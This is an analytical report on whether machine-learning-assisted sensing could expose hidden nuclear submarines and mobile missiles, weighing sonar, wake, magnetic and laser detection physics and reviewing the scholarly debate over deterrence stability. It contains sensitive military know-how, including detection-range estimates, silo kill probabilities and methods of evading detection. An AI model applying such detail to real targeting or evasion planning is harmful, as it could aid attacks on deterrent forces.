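# AI-Enabled Sensing, the Survival of Hidden Nuclear Forces, and Pressure to Deploy Untested Systems

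## How nuclear forces survive by hiding, and what machine learning might change

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The threat is credible only if some of those weapons would survive an enemy's attempt to destroy them. Strategists call retaliation by the surviving forces a second strike. Survivability is the chance that enough of a force survives the first attack to carry one out. Submarines at sea and missile-carrying vehicles on land survive mainly because an enemy does not know where they are. For about a decade, specialists have argued over whether better sensors, with machine learning to sort the data, could change that.

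### Second strike, counterforce and damage limitation

A counterforce attack targets an enemy's nuclear weapons and their command system rather than its cities. The most ambitious form is the disarming strike, which is meant to leave the victim unable to retaliate effectively. Damage limitation is a less ambitious goal. A state that thinks nuclear war is coming anyway may try to reduce the harm it will suffer by destroying as many enemy weapons as it can before they are launched, and perhaps by shooting down some of the rest with missile defences. Even partial success might save lives, but the attacker has to destroy nearly all the weapons to save many.

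Charles Glaser (2025), in *The End of MAD?*, estimates that tens or low hundreds of warheads could inflict catastrophic, potentially society-destroying damage. During the Cold War, he writes, this produced a near consensus that a rich and technically advanced state could always keep enough warheads to do such damage after an attack. It could build very many warheads, hide submarines relatively easily and harden its missile silos, while missile defence faced problems that nobody could solve against an opponent who kept adapting. Two such states end up in mutual assured destruction, or MAD, which Glaser describes as a condition rather than a strategy, because each side can destroy the other after absorbing its attack, however hard either tries to escape.

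Analysts drew two conclusions from this that still shape the subject. The first was that only the absolute number of surviving weapons mattered, so a lead in total warheads gave little advantage. The second was that all-out war was most likely to start if a government became convinced that its rival was about to launch a large nuclear attack and struck the rival's forces first to protect itself.

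### Hardening, numbers and concealment

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press are the two political scientists who have done most to challenge that consensus. Their Belfer Center policy brief *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), drawn from their article "The New Era of Counterforce", describes three ways to protect an arsenal. A state can harden its weapons, keep many of them in varied forms, or conceal them.

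Hardening usually means a reinforced underground silo. An enemy knows where the silo is, so the missile's survival depends on incoming warheads landing too far away to crush it. Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and, with better guidance, about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. If each warhead has a chance *p* of destroying its silo, and *k* warheads are aimed at each silo, the share that survives is (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. Two warheads against each of 200 silos would have left about 166 standing in 1985 and would leave about two now. This calculation overstates the attacker's chances because it treats every failure as independent, when one undiscovered fault could affect the whole salvo. It also assumes that the missiles are still in their silos when the warheads land, but a state that practises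 launch on warning fires them as soon as sensors report an attack.

A larger nuclear force is harder to eliminate because an attacker has more to destroy, so the reduction in warheads since the Cold War has favoured the attacker. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated) estimates that the world total peaked at about 70,300 warheads in 1986 and was roughly 12,187 at the start of 2026.

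Submarines and truck-mounted missiles survive mainly by staying hidden. They have little armour against a nuclear explosion, and once an enemy has found one and can strike it in time, not much else protects it. A single submarine can also carry many warheads. The United States has about 970 warheads deployed on at most 12 working missile submarines, or about 80 per boat. Each American silo missile carries one, so losing one submarine would mean losing as many warheads as in about 80 silos.

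The five largest established nuclear powers mix these protections in very different proportions. The figures below are January 2026 estimates from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. They have become harder to check since the expiry in February 2026 of the last treaty under which the United States and Russia declared their deployed forces. An SSBN is a nuclear-powered submarine that carries long-range nuclear missiles, and an ICBM is a land-based missile of intercontinental range.

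| State | SSBNs | ICBM launchers | Main nuclear aircraft | Warheads in military stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14 | 400, all in silos | 65 heavy bombers | 3,700 |
| Russia | 13 | 324, some in silos and some mobile | 60 heavy bombers | 4,400 |
| China | 6 | 320 in new silos, 132 mobile, 23 of an older type | 20 bombers | 620 |
| France | 4 | None | 50 fighters | 290 |
| Britain | 4 | None | None | 225 |

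At any time, about two American and two Russian submarines in the table are unavailable because of long refits, as are one of Britain's four and one of France's four. Britain always keeps at least one submarine on patrol, with about 40 warheads aboard, and that submarine might be the only part of its deterrent to survive a surprise attack. France also has nuclear-armed aircraft, but assigns 240 of its 290 warheads to submarines.

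Russia and China hide some of their missiles on land by using mobile launchers, vehicles that carry, raise and fire a ballistic missile and survive by moving. Russia's most numerous ICBM, the Yars, has 204 launchers, including both silos and mobile launchers. China has 132 mobile ICBM launchers and about 300 launchers for a shorter-range missile, the DF-26. Kristensen and Korda estimate that roughly a third of the DF-26 launchers have a nuclear role. China has also dug three new fields of silos, and the US Department of Defense judged in 2025 that more than 100 of the silos held missiles.

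A breakthrough in sensing would therefore threaten some countries' forces more than others. A method for finding mobile launchers would not affect American, British or French forces, but one for finding submarines would threaten Britain's entire force. Even then, the United States would still have 400 silos that an attacker would have to hit individually.

### What a classifier does with sensor data

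Searching for hidden weapons produces far more data than people can examine, including satellite photographs, radar images, radio intercepts and recordings from underwater microphones. A classifier is a program that sorts each item into one of several categories chosen in advance, as a spam filter does with email.

Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, explain how engineers build an image classifier from a deep neural network, which passes numbers through many layers of simple computing units. They begin with a large collection of images that people have labelled, such as cars, trucks and boats. Every connection in the network starts with a random weight. The training program runs an image through the network, compares the output with the correct label, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the network should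 also be able to sort images that were not in the collection. To hunt missiles, analysts would feed in pictures of launcher-like vehicles from a wide area and hope to get back the few real launchers. The US military has funded similar research on programs that search satellite images and other data for signs that North Korea or another adversary is preparing to launch a missile.

A neural network that performs well on data resembling its training data can fail badly on data that differ. Fetter and Sankaran describe a US Air Force experiment, made public in 2021, in which engineers trained a target-recognition program on views of a single missile from an oblique angle. When they tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above, it was right about 25 per cent of the time, though its output indicated a 90 per cent success rate. Models have improved a good deal since then, but a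 country hiding its launchers may not show all its decoys and disguises in peacetime, and engineers cannot train or test a model on those they have never observed.

Recognising a target in an image is also only one of four separate tasks. If an array of underwater microphones picks up an unexplained hum, the operators have detected something. They identify it by matching the hum to a particular class of submarine, and locate it by working out that the source lies within two kilometres of a certain point. They track it by continually updating that position without losing the submarine or confusing it with another vessel.

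Machine learning helps most directly with detection and identification, because both involve sorting data already collected. It can also help with tracking, by linking sightings and predicting movements, but it cannot supply observations from times when no sensor was collecting data. In 2024, the company Planet's 21 SkySat imaging satellites could photograph a given place about six times a day. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be 160 kilometres away by the next picture. Planet's planned expansion to as many as 30 pictures a day would cut that distance to about 32 kilometres, a large improvement that would still leave a wide area to search.

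The rarity of launchers causes a further difficulty that a more accurate classifier only partly removes. Suppose a region contains *T* launchers and *N* other vehicles, and the classifier wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the others. Analysts then receive *f* × *N* false alarms and at most *T* correct detections. Fetter and Sankaran note that an error rate of only 0.01 per cent could produce about 100 false targets for every true one, which corresponds to checking a million other vehicles for each launcher. With ten thousand other vehicles per launcher, the same classifier would give one false alarm for each real target, so narrowing the search area can matter as much as improving the algorithm.

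Checking detections with a different sensor also reduces false alarms. If the two sensors' errors were unrelated, a second sensor with a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent would remove all but one in ten thousand of the first sensor's false alarms. In practice the errors are often related, because a truck that resembles a launcher in a photograph may also resemble one on radar, especially if it is a decoy.

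### The dispute over survivability

Lieber and Press argue that the computer revolution has weakened both hardening and concealment, while smaller arsenals offer less protection through numbers. Their evidence on concealment is mostly a comparison over time. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. A quarter of a century later, the United States had better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, collected more kinds of signal for longer, and could pass the results to commanders faster. Lieber and Press also write that, for periods of the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on deployment. They treat artificial intelligence as one of several advances that compound the effect of accuracy and sensing, not as the centre of their case.

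They are also more careful than summaries of their work usually are. The Belfer Center brief concedes that finding mobile forces "remains a major challenge" and that states can still deploy arsenals that would survive. It concludes that a gap is widening between the strongest states, which should manage to protect their own forces and threaten those of others, and weaker states with small arsenals, which will struggle.

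In one early reply, *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas objected that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid basis for doubting the survival of American missile submarines. The objection is narrow, but it concerns the largest single part of the American deterrent, and it cannot be answered by pointing to a general improvement in sensors.

Glaser's special issue of the *Journal of Strategic Studies* covered the broader question, with separate articles on mobile missiles, missile submarines, command systems, missile defence and Chinese views of deterrence. His overview concludes that American prospects for damage limitation are "poor and declining". Fetter and Sankaran, who surveyed the technologies for the issue, accept that constant surveillance could threaten forces that depend on hiding, but judge that a technically mature and determined adversary can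 offset the danger for now through camouflage, deception and other means. *Variable MADness*, a newsletter essay that discusses Glaser's work, reports his view that modest spending on retaliatory forces readily offsets very large spending on the means to attack them.

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Lieber and Press ask whether hiding is getting harder, while Glaser asks whether the United States could destroy so much of a major rival's force that the remainder could no longer cause a catastrophe. Both can be right. Russia has about 1,600 warheads deployed on its land and sea missiles, so an attack that destroyed 95 per cent of them would leave about 80, well within Glaser's range for ruinous damage. China would have less margin, because destroying the same share of its 620 warheads would leave about 31, and it keeps most of its warheads in storage, away from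 their missiles. The same calculation for North Korea, which has about 60 warheads, leaves three.

Opinions differ on whether three would be enough to deter. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS), describes an "optimistic" school that holds that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because an attacker cannot rule out some retaliation. On that view, sensors would have to be nearly perfect before they changed what a sane government would risk. The evidence so far favours Glaser on Russia, but on small arsenals it favours Lieber and Press, at least on the direction of change.

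### The chain of claims

The worry that machine learning will destabilize nuclear deterrence and push states to deploy systems they have not properly tested combines four claims. It will come fully true only if all four are correct.

1. Sensors and algorithms can find hidden forces, and can keep track of nearly all of them at once. Submarines and mobile launchers pose separate problems here, and success against one would say little about the other.

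2. A strike could use the finding. Weapons would have to reach the targets before they moved, in sufficient numbers, and destroy enough of them together that the survivors could not retaliate effectively.

3. Leaders believe that this is possible, or soon will be. They can believe it even if it is false, since each side keeps its best sensors secret and governments tend to plan for the worst. Kroenig, who is sceptical of much of this literature, already described the idea that new technology endangers nuclear forces as an "emerging conventional wisdom". And in a joint statement of 2022, which Fetter and Sankaran quote, Russia and China denounced American plans for missile defence combined with precise non-nuclear weapons for "disarming strikes".

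4. The belief shortens testing. A government that fears for its second strike, or fears a rival's lead, would have to respond by fielding autonomous systems, meaning machines that select and carry out actions without further human input once someone has activated them, before trials have shown how reliable they are under realistic conditions, including deception by an enemy.

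## Detecting a submarine by sound, wake or magnetic field

Seawater stops radio waves and most light within a short distance, but low-frequency sound can travel through it for hundreds of kilometres. Navies have therefore hunted submarines mainly by listening for them, and submarine builders have put most of their effort into making them quiet. A submarine also stirs the water around it, distorts the Earth's magnetic field and reflects or blocks light. Engineers have proposed using each of these effects to find submarines.

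### From hydrophone to decision

Passive sonar detects sound without sending any out, so it does not reveal the listener's position. It uses hydrophones, underwater microphones that turn changes in water pressure into electrical signals. A single hydrophone picks up sound from every direction, so navies combine many of them in an array to separate sounds by direction. An array may sit on the hull of a ship or submarine, trail behind it on a long cable, or lie on the seabed. A computer delays the signal from each hydrophone by a slightly different amount, so that sound from one chosen direction lines up and adds together while sound from elsewhere partly cancels. Repeating the calculation with other delays covers many directions at the same time.

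The computer then separates the sound from each direction into its frequencies. Pumps, turbines and generators turn at steady speeds and give off steady tones, which appear as narrow lines on a chart of frequency against time. Propeller blades make a broader hiss that rises and falls as they turn, and a second kind of analysis recovers that rhythm. An algorithm or an operator then compares the sound in each direction and frequency band with the background and decides whether a submarine is there. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, points out that passive sonar at first gives only the direction of a noisy submarine. The listener has to manoeuvre to work out its location.

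### The sonar equation

Engineers predict whether a sonar will pick up a submarine by adding gains and losses in decibels. The scale is logarithmic. Ten decibels more means ten times the power, and three decibels more means about twice the power. Detection by passive sonar is possible when

SL − TL − NL + AG ≥ DT

where the terms have these meanings:

- SL, the source level, is the strength of the submarine's sound one metre away from it.
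- TL, the transmission loss, is the amount by which that sound weakens on its way to the array.
- NL, the noise level, is the background from waves, shipping, sea life and the listener's own vessel.
- AG, the array gain, is the advantage of the whole array over one hydrophone in separating the submarine from the noise.
- DT, the detection threshold, is the margin over the noise that the processing needs before it can report a submarine reliably.

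Suppose a submarine has a source level of 120 decibels. A Chinese publication from the early 2000s, which Stefanick cites, gave that figure for China's Jin-class missile submarine. The other values are round numbers chosen for illustration: 70 decibels of noise, 20 of array gain and a threshold of 10. The sound can lose up to 60 decibels and still be detectable. If it spreads evenly in all directions (spherical spreading), the transmission loss at a range of *r* metres is 20 log<sub>10</sub> *r* decibels, so the loss reaches 60 decibels at 1,000 metres.

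Better processing that lowers the detection threshold by 3 decibels extends the range from 1,000 metres to about 1,410 metres. Making the submarine 10 decibels quieter instead cuts the range to about 316 metres. The area a sensor covers grows with the square of its range, so the first change doubles that area and the second reduces it to a tenth.

In real oceans, the surface and the seabed, or layers of water at different temperatures, can trap sound over long distances so that it spreads outwards in only two dimensions. The loss then grows as 10 log<sub>10</sub> *r*, so the same 3 decibels double the range and the same 10 decibels of quieting divide it by ten. Good conditions for long-range listening therefore magnify the effect of any change either side makes. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) concludes that warming will affect the ability of submarines to hide by altering how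 sound travels underwater.

A navy can detect quieter submarines by using longer arrays or listening for longer, but it needs large increases in either to gain a few decibels. In ideal conditions, doubling the number of hydrophones adds 3 decibels of array gain, while listening for twice as long to a faint, steady sound lowers the detection threshold by only about 1.5 decibels. To make up for a submarine that has become 10 decibels quieter, the navy would need ten times as many hydrophones or about a hundred times as long to listen. Stefanick explains that both approaches have limits, because a longer array needs a longer vessel to carry it, or more careful manoeuvring if the vessel tows it, and a long listening time is of little use when the situation is changing quickly. Random variations in the ocean also scramble the sound over distance and time, so the hydrophones' signals no longer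 line up and the gain falls short of the ideal.

### Missed submarines and false alarms

Operators partly choose the detection threshold. According to Stefanick, a sonar searching a large area makes thousands or millions of decisions an hour, almost all of them about water with no submarine in it. Random noise will often cross a low threshold, but raising the threshold means missing faint submarines.

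A simplified example shows how harsh the trade-off can be. It assumes that noise follows a bell curve, and its unit of sound is one standard deviation, the typical size of the noise's random fluctuations. One submarine raises the average reading by four units. A second submarine, 3 decibels quieter, has half the power and raises it by two.

| Threshold, in units of fluctuation | False alarms per million decisions | Chance of detecting the first submarine | Chance of detecting the quieter one |
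|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | About 1,000 | 82% | 14% |
| 4.75 | About 1 | 23% | 0.3% |

These probabilities apply to a single decision. A submarine that stays within range gives the sonar more chances to detect it, which help most if the noise varies between them. But a system that produces a thousand false alarms an hour would soon use up the ships and aircraft available to check them, and Stefanick warns that too many false alarms can make it impossible to follow a submarine over time. No algorithm can eliminate the trade-off between missed submarines and false alarms, but a better one makes the submarine stand out more clearly, so operators can miss fewer submarines for the same number of false alarms.

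### Quieter submarines

Passive detection ranges seem to be shrinking despite better sonar. Stefanick judges that new processing methods that use knowledge of the surrounding water are unlikely to offset the fall in submarine noise. Nuclear submarines have become so hard to hear that they sometimes run into each other. The British and French missile submarines *Vanguard* and *Triomphant* collided in the Atlantic in 2009.

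Countries differ considerably in how quiet their submarines are. Stefanick describes the American Ohio class as probably the quietest nuclear submarines in the world, and the United States is building an even quieter successor. He thinks Russia's newest missile submarines, the Borei class, may be approaching American levels. The evidence on China conflicts. In 2009, American naval intelligence rated China's Jin class as easier to detect than Russia's older Akula class of nuclear-powered attack submarines (SSNs), which hunt ships and other submarines, while Chinese sources compared the Jin to the American Los Angeles class. In *Chinese Submarine Warfare*, published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence research institute, Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal (2025) recall that the Japanese navy easily picked up the steady tones of a Chinese attack submarine near the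 Senkaku islands in 2018, even though it was probably moving slowly. They expect China's next missile submarine, the Type 096, to be quieter.

Active sonar can find even a quiet submarine by sending out a pulse of sound and detecting the echo, so it has become more important as submarines have grown quieter. But the sound weakens both on its way to the submarine and on its way back, and the submarine receives it after only the first leg. A submarine can therefore usually detect the searcher from much further away than the searcher can detect it, and turn aside. Coatings that absorb sound weaken the echo further.

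### What machine learning adds

Machine learning can lower the detection threshold in the sonar equation by picking out faint patterns that older methods miss. It can also reduce false alarms by recognising when a sound comes from a trawler, which would let operators use a more sensitive setting. Kaushal told Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* (2024) that submarine hunters have enough good sensors but more and messier data than people can sort through, which is a reason to expect some benefit from machine learning.

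Most public research concerns the second of these uses, called underwater acoustic target recognition, in which a program must identify a ship's type from a recording. *ONCship* (Cao, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) compares the main public collections of recordings, including the large new one it introduces.

| Collection | Year | Hours of sound | Vessel types | Where recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShipsEar | 2016 | 2.8 | 11 | Vigo, Spain |
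| DeepShip | 2021 | 47 | 4 | British Columbia, Canada |
| IARA | 2025 | 130 | 34 | Santos Basin, Brazil |
| UniqueShip | 2026 | 3,437 | 11 | British Columbia, Canada |
| ONCship | 2026 | 4,521 | 22 | British Columbia, Canada |

Researchers often report accuracies above 95 per cent on the two oldest collections. *Towards Deployable Underwater Vessel Classification* (Soti, Sone and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to distrust such scores. The paper's small neural network reached 99.1 per cent on a version of ShipsEar that other people had already cut into five-second clips and divided into training and test sets. That version did not show whether clips from the same recording had ended up in both sets. If they had, the network might have learned to recognise the recording by its background and equipment, without learning much about the type of ship.

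Soti and colleagues therefore turned to DeepShip, where they could keep all of each recording in one set. Their best test score fell to 0.72 on macro F1, a measure that combines missed and mistaken identifications and weights each ship type equally, with 1 as a perfect score. They also tried to repeat a published result of 95.13 per cent on DeepShip. Their version correctly identified 99.47 per cent of its training clips but only 62.13 per cent of the clips from other recordings. The publication omitted some details of the original method, so they could not say exactly what caused the gap. An earlier team that separated the ShipsEar recordings in the same way got between 64 and 70 per cent.

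A network with about 71 times as many adjustable parameters did slightly worse than the small one on the clips that Soti and colleagues used to choose between models. This suggests that the lack of varied recordings is a bigger limit than computing power. Cao and colleagues built ONCship to address that lack. They started with 20,000 hours of recordings from six seabed stations and matched the sound to the radio signals that ships use to broadcast their identity and position. A model trained first on these recordings and general audio, with only a simple final layer then trained on DeepShip, classified 62.45 per cent of DeepShip's sounds correctly. Guessing among four equally common types would give 25 per cent.

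Cao and colleagues also tested whether models could recognise a particular ship on a later voyage, which is closer to what a navy wants. The best models identified the correct ship more than 53 per cent of the time and included it in their top five answers nearly 69 per cent of the time. This is promising, given the number of possible answers. However, the models were choosing from a list of ships already in their training data, and a submarine hunter cannot count on having such a list.

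Unfamiliar waters also make recognition harder. *Multi-Spectrogram Test-Time Adaptation for Open-Set Underwater Acoustic Target Recognition on Recording-Ordered Streams* (2026) describes a system that must also detect when a ship belongs to none of the types it knows. One method of detecting unknown types worked best on recordings from the DeepShip dataset under simulated sea conditions. Different equipment or a different path through the water can make even a familiar type of ship sound new, so another method was more reliable when a model trained on DeepShip was tested on recordings from the ShipsEar dataset. The system estimates how much the incoming sound has changed and uses that estimate to choose between the two methods.

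There is evidence that better models can narrow this gap. *From Human Speech to Ocean Signals* (2026) adapts a large model built for human speech. After training on DeepShip, the model correctly classified 80 per cent of five-second clips and 97 per cent of full-length recordings from an unfamiliar environment, while a conventional network's performance collapsed. The unfamiliar recordings were of passenger ships in ShipsEar, a type also found in DeepShip's Canadian recordings. The test therefore shows that a model trained on a loud, common kind of ship in one sea can recognise it in another. It is weaker evidence of how a model would perform on a kind of vessel absent from its training data.

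Accuracy should fall as a vessel gets quieter, because its signal sinks towards the noise and the tones that distinguish it from other vessels disappear. Soti and colleagues do not report scores at different signal-to-noise ratios, so their results don't show how large this drop is. DeepShip's recordings come from ships that passed near the hydrophones, and ONCship limits its close-range recordings to ships within two kilometres. Merchant ships are also far louder than modern missile submarines. If the difference is 40 decibels, then under spherical spreading a submarine would have to come within 20 metres of the hydrophone to sound as loud as a merchant ship two kilometres away.

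The public collections also contain little or nothing from the submarines that matter. *Modulation Feature Enhancement with a Multi-Stage Attention Network* (2026) lists ShipsEar's classes, which range from dredgers and mussel boats to trawlers and ocean liners but include no submarines. DeepShip covers cargo ships, passenger ships, tankers and tugs. ONCship takes its labels from ships' radio broadcasts, which a submerged submarine does not make. Navies have their own secret recordings, and one that has followed a rival's submarines for decades could train a much better classifier than any university could, though outsiders cannot tell how much better. Even that navy would have few recordings of a new class of submarine, or of an old one running more quietly than it does in peacetime.

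### Wakes, magnetic fields and lasers

If submarines become too quiet to detect by sound, navies might look for other traces. David Stupples, an electronic engineer at City St George's, University of London, argued in The Conversation that navies are turning to methods that detect a submarine's effects on its surroundings. His examples were satellites that look for ripples and temperature changes on the sea surface, and magnetic sensors that use quantum physics. Each method must overcome a physical limit that better software alone will not remove.

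A moving submarine pushes water aside and raises small waves on the surface above it. The waves that keep pace with it have a length of 2π*v*²/*g*, where *v* is its speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. That is about 68 metres at 20 knots and 4 metres at 5 knots. The motion of such a wave weakens by a factor of more than 500 for each wavelength of depth, and the same rule limits how much of a deep submarine's disturbance reaches the surface. A submarine at a depth of 100 metres is about one and a half wavelengths down at 20 knots but about 24 wavelengths down at 5 knots, so at the lower speed almost none of its disturbance reaches the surface.

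According to Fetter and Sankaran, a shallow, fast submarine raises waves of 0.1 to 0.2 metres. A satellite might detect these with synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines echoes gathered along the satellite's path into a detailed image. But the radar would have to use its sharpest setting, which keeps the beam on one small patch of sea, so the operators would already need to know where the submarine was. When the radar scans a wide area, its resolution is about ten times worse. A submarine travelling at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres produces no detectable surface waves.

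A missile submarine is about 170 metres long. Besides making waves, it leaves turbulence behind it and mixes water of different temperatures, even at a few knots. Stefanick accepts that radar satellites can sometimes detect surface changes caused by a submarine, but he knows of no evidence that they can reliably search the open ocean for missile submarines moving slowly at great depth. Captains can make detection harder by staying slow and deep, which is how they prefer to patrol anyway.

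Speed and depth offer less protection against magnetic sensors. A steel hull distorts the Earth's magnetic field even when the submarine is standing still, and water does not block the effect. Distance does. Coy (2025), in *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, an undergraduate thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), works out how far away a sensor could detect the new American Columbia class. From a distance, the submarine resembles a bar magnet whose field weakens with the cube of the distance. The greatest detection range is roughly

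*d* = (μ<sub>0</sub>*m* / 2π*B*)<sup>1/3</sup>

where *m* is the submarine's magnetic strength, *B* is the weakest field the sensor can pick out and μ<sub>0</sub> is a physical constant. Because of the cube root, a sensor ten times as sensitive reaches only about 2.15 times as far. The range would grow tenfold only if the sensitivity improved a thousandfold.

One detector already in use on anti-submarine helicopters, a quantum device that measures the behaviour of helium atoms, has a range of 1,200 metres, according to its manufacturer. Coy's formula gives a range of about 10 kilometres for a much more sensitive superconducting sensor, of a kind that hospitals use to measure the brain's magnetic fields. He treats this as an upper limit because it ignores every magnetic disturbance except the submarine's. In an experiment with an airborne sensor of this kind, random fluctuations of about 0.01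 nanotesla, several million times weaker than the Earth's field, remained after the researchers had filtered out what they could. If that is the weakest field the sensor can detect, the formula gives a range of about 2.7 kilometres.

Stupples writes that quantum sensors could "in theory" detect a steel hull tens of kilometres away. By Coy's formula, a range of 30 kilometres would require the sensor to pick out a field more than a thousand times weaker than the noise left in that experiment. *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, is more confident still, and compares the sensors' coming effect on undersea warfare to radar's effect on the air war over Europe. Quantum sensors may well change navigation and other military tasks, but for finding submarines, the background noise and the fact that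 range grows only with the cube root of sensitivity are strong reasons to doubt the comparison. Crews also already have their submarines demagnetised from time to time, and designers could reduce the hull's field further by using less magnetic metals, as the Soviet Union did when it built some hulls of titanium, or by fitting coils that partly cancel the field.

Aircraft can use lasers to search below the sea surface, because blue-green light passes through water better than other colours. But each metre of water still removes a constant fraction of the light. If clear ocean water removes about 5 per cent per metre, light that travels to a depth of 100 metres and back returns with less than a twenty-thousandth of its strength, before any loss from reflection. Doubling the depth to 200 metres reduces it by the same factor again. At that rate, a laser ten times as powerful would reach only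 about 23 metres deeper. CSIS's *Non-acoustic Submarine Detection* credits the US Navy's airborne mine-hunting laser with a 200-metre capability and bases its projections on a Chinese programme, Project Guanlan. Modern submarines can dive deeper than 200 metres, and cloudy coastal water is much less transparent. Daylight, waves and fish also add clutter to the signal.

### The Chinese claim of 5 per cent survival

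In August 2025 a team led by Meng Hao, an engineer at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute, published a study in the journal *Electronics Optics & Control* claiming that artificial intelligence could defeat submarine stealth. The study drew wide attention in September, and Stephen Chen reported on it for the *South China Morning Post* in *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%*. The system combines data from radar, underwater sensors and sonar buoys dropped by helicopters with measurements of the water's temperature and salinity. It continually updates its picture of the sea and recommends where to search next, rather than following a fixed search pattern. According to Chen, only one submarine in 20 would be likely to escape detection and attack.

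The figure came from a computer simulation. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) reports a slightly different result, that the system located the target in about 95 per cent of cases, which is not the same as sinking it. The simulated submarines could zigzag and release decoys, and the system adjusted its search in response. Paul Schmitt of the US Naval War College, who spoke to DW, agreed that AI could help submarine hunters combine data from many sensors. But he considered a fully networked system optimistic for now, because the underwater environment is so complex and submarine designers keep responding.

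Black and Kaushal note that the simulation assumed several linked layers of active and passive sensors and, presumably, detailed knowledge of how the target submarines sound. Such a network would require placing a great deal of equipment in the right waters beforehand. They therefore read the result as support for the idea of AI-assisted, layered defence, but not as proof that China has yet developed and tested the sensors, processing centres and underwater communications it would need. The network would work mainly in waters that China already controls and in narrow passages.

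China is trying to build such a system. Asia Times describes a five-layer "Transparent Ocean" network of satellites, uncrewed boats, underwater gliders, seabed sensors and a data centre. In *Statement for the Record*, written for a US congressional commission, Erickson (2026) judges that China's submarine hunting is improving unevenly. China is developing layered detection inside the First Island Chain, the line of islands from Japan past Taiwan to the Philippines, but Erickson finds its abilities much more limited beyond the chain.

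Even if the simulation is accurate, its 5 per cent figure applies only to the waters it covers. American attack submarines would have to enter those waters to defend Taiwan, and Black and Kaushal think that the sensors could pose a significant risk to them. American missile submarines do not need to go there and can patrol tens of millions of square kilometres of open ocean, where nobody has laid the sensors that the simulation assumes. The study is therefore evidence about the danger to attack submarines near China, and it has little bearing on the survival of the American deterrent. A network that finds intruders near the Chinese coast may even help to protect China's own missile submarines.

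### Forecasts of a transparent ocean

Stupples's article goes much further than the Chinese study, suggesting that by the 2030s sensors might reveal what is in the oceans as thoroughly as radar revealed what was in the skies in the last century. His case depends mainly on combining sensors. Hundreds of cheap uncrewed boats would carry sonar, radar and magnetometers and share their data, and satellites would direct them to anything unusual. Optical fibres in seabed internet cables would detect sound, which stretches them slightly as it passes. AI would merge these signals, run continuously and learn to predict where submarines were likely to go. Stupples cites the US Navy's uncrewed *Sea Hunter*, which has followed a diesel-electric submarine for extended periods, as an early example. He calls the larger vision "technically ambitious" for now and acknowledges that differences in temperature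 and salinity between layers of water distort signals and cause algorithms to make errors.

Eli Sanchez, a researcher at MIT, reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026). Of the technologies most often cited in this debate, he found that only AI applied to passive sonar signals could improve the detection of missile submarines. He expects the improvement to be incremental, and considers it highly unlikely that a threat to these submarines will emerge in the coming decades. In his summary of an earlier presentation, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, he argues that quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors do not address the problems that currently limit detection, and that satellites and lasers would need advances far beyond anything plausible in the foreseeable future.

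The sonar equation suggests why a more sensitive hydrophone might make so little difference. In most of the ocean, hydrophones can already pick up the background noise, so a better one would record both the submarine and the noise more faithfully, and the gap between them would stay the same. A fibre-optic cable can detect sound along a line that crosses a whole ocean, but the submarine's sound still has to reach some part of the cable and stand out from the noise there.

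The argument about combining sensors is more serious, because several weak signs of a submarine can add up to a strong one. But at least two sensors have to be within range of the submarine at about the same time. With magnetic detection limited to a few kilometres and passive sonar ranges shrinking, this is likely only where the sensors are close together, which a navy can arrange in a strait or outside a port. Coy, drawing on earlier work, estimates that covering the oceans would take about a million floating magnetic detectors, even if each had a range of 10 kilometres. Stupples does not say how many boats his network would need or how far their sensors would have to reach, so it is hard to check his date against the physics. Sanchez's estimates can be checked this way, and on the public evidence they are more convincing.

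These findings have two limits. First, Sanchez based his view of AI on unclassified research, which has the same shortage of submarine recordings as the work on ships, so a navy with better data could be further ahead. Second, his finding covers submarines that are already hard to detect. The Belfer Center's summary of his article confines the conclusion to missile submarines that are "currently survivable", and China's older boats may not all qualify. The same improvement in sensing adds more range against a boat that is easier to detect. A gain of 3 decibels adds about 400 metres to a detection range of one kilometre, but about four kilometres to a range of ten.

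## Searching an ocean and tracking a whole submarine fleet

The sonar equation applies once a submarine is near a sensor. To disarm a rival at sea, a navy would have to get a sensor near every missile submarine on patrol and then keep contact with all of them until it attacked. A single detection is not enough, because the submarine keeps moving.

### How long a search takes

Suppose an attack submarine searches at speed *v* and detects any submarine that comes within a fixed distance on either side. It sweeps a strip of sea whose width, *w*, is twice that distance. If a missile submarine is equally likely to be anywhere in a region of area *A*, the chance of finding it in a given hour is about *vw*/*A*. The missile submarine may wander into water that the hunter has already searched, so the chance is the same in every later hour. The probability of finding it by time *t* is then

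*P* = 1 − exp(−*vwt*/*A*)

If the missile submarine stayed still, the hunter could sweep the region in parallel lanes and be certain to find it within a time *A*/*vw*. A search of that length has only a 63 per cent chance of finding a moving submarine. Raising the chance to 95 per cent takes three times as long, and no amount of searching makes detection certain.

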